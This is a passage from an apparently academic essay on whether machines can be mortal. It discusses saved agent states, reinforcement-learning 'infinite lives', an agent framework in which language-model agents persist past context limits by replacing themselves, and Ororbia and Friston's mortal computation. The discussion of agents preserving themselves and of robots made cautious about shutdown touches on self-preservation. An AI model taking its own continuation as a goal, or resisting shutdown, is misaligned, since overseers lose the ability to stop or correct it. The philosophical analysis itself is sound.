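*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) raises a related objection about real energy. A data centre consumes a great deal of energy, but it has no metabolism because the hardware does nothing to keep itself intact. If the power fails, the hardware stops executing instructions and can start again later, rather than dying. This objection doesn't depend on the idealist view of consciousness behind the paper's wider argument, and it applies equally to the robot on the shelf.

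### Copies and restarts

Chen and Chen's experiment also shows that death is an odd concept when an agent's state can be saved. To compare seven policies, they ran the same adult agent from one saved state under each policy until it died. Each death was final within the simulation, but the experimenters could return to the saved state at any time.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes this a general objection to reinforcement learning. It argues that an agent in training has "infinite lives", because death is only a signal that ends an episode, so nothing is at stake for it. The paper adds that such agents discount later rewards to keep a sum finite, not because they are mortal. That is the discount's purpose, but an agent that discounts by 1% per step values the future exactly as an agent with a 1% chance of dying at each step would. Having many lives in training doesn't settle the matter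 either. Natural selection also works through many deaths, and animals inherit caution without having to die to learn it. A robot could learn caution in simulation and then work in a body that nobody will replace.

Restarts matter more after training. If a technician will soon restore the robot from a backup, shutdown reduces its empowerment no more than a pause of the same length would. But the robot chooses actions based on its model's predictions, so if the model leaves out the backup, the robot will be just as cautious as one that has none. A designer who wants only the caution could therefore give the robot a model that wrongly predicts shutdown will be permanent. Real mortality is needed only for the claim about meaning, the part of the proposal without experimental support.

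Christov-Moore and colleagues define mortality by two conditions. The agent's own model must allow no continuation from a terminal state, and no outside reset may bring the agent back. A robot with a backup it doesn't know about meets the first condition but fails the second.

With software, it may be unclear which event is the death. *Quine* (2026) describes language-model agents that run as ordinary operating-system processes. It calls running out of room for context "cognitive death" and the end of the process "physical death", and provides ways to persist through both. An agent near its context limit can replace itself with a fresh instance that has no memory of the conversation but keeps the same process number, open files and stored notes. Whether the agent has survived depends on what one chooses to count as the agent.

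### Programs that cannot outlive their hardware

Mortal computation is the most direct answer to the problem of copies. A mortal program is inseparable from the hardware that runs it, so everything it has learned is lost when the hardware fails. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) contrast this with ordinary software, which they call immortal because it can move to a new machine when the old one fails.

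They argue partly from energy use. In a conventional computer, moving data between the processor and separate memory chips uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it. Hardware that stores and processes data in the same place, as a brain does, avoids most of that power use. This is a good reason to build such hardware, but it is irrelevant to whether the machine has anything at stake.

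Drawing on the free-energy principle and philosophy, Ororbia and Friston hold that an agent's behaviour stems from "a primal impetus to preserve its identity". In a footnote, they add that the principle strictly starts from a thing's existence and leads to a description of it as self-evidencing, so it doesn't supply the impetus. Their definition of a mortal computer supplies one separately by requiring the computer to have specified states that it must maintain, such as not overheating.

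They divide mortal computers into three classes. A homeostatic one corrects departures from its required states, an allostatic one also anticipates them, and an autopoietic one can repair and copy itself as well. Their example of the simplest class is Ashby's homeostat, a mid-twentieth-century electromechanical device. When its variables left their target range, it tried other settings until some brought them back, and it could adapt to physical damage.

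The homeostat also shows that a machine can be hard to copy without being precarious. Its behaviour depended on its particular switches and circuits but, like a thermostat, it did nothing to maintain them.

The best candidates on Ororbia and Friston's list for machines that can die are made from living cells. Xenobots, tiny machines built from frog cells, heal when damaged and can live for months by breaking down nutrients around them. Brain organoids are cultures grown from stem cells, and Ororbia and Friston cite experiments in which such tissue learned to play the video game Pong. Both would fall apart if their metabolism stopped, and nobody could restore them from a backup. But the cells were already precarious before anyone made a machine out of them, so these examples don't show that either empowerment or free energy can make a machine precarious if it isn't already.
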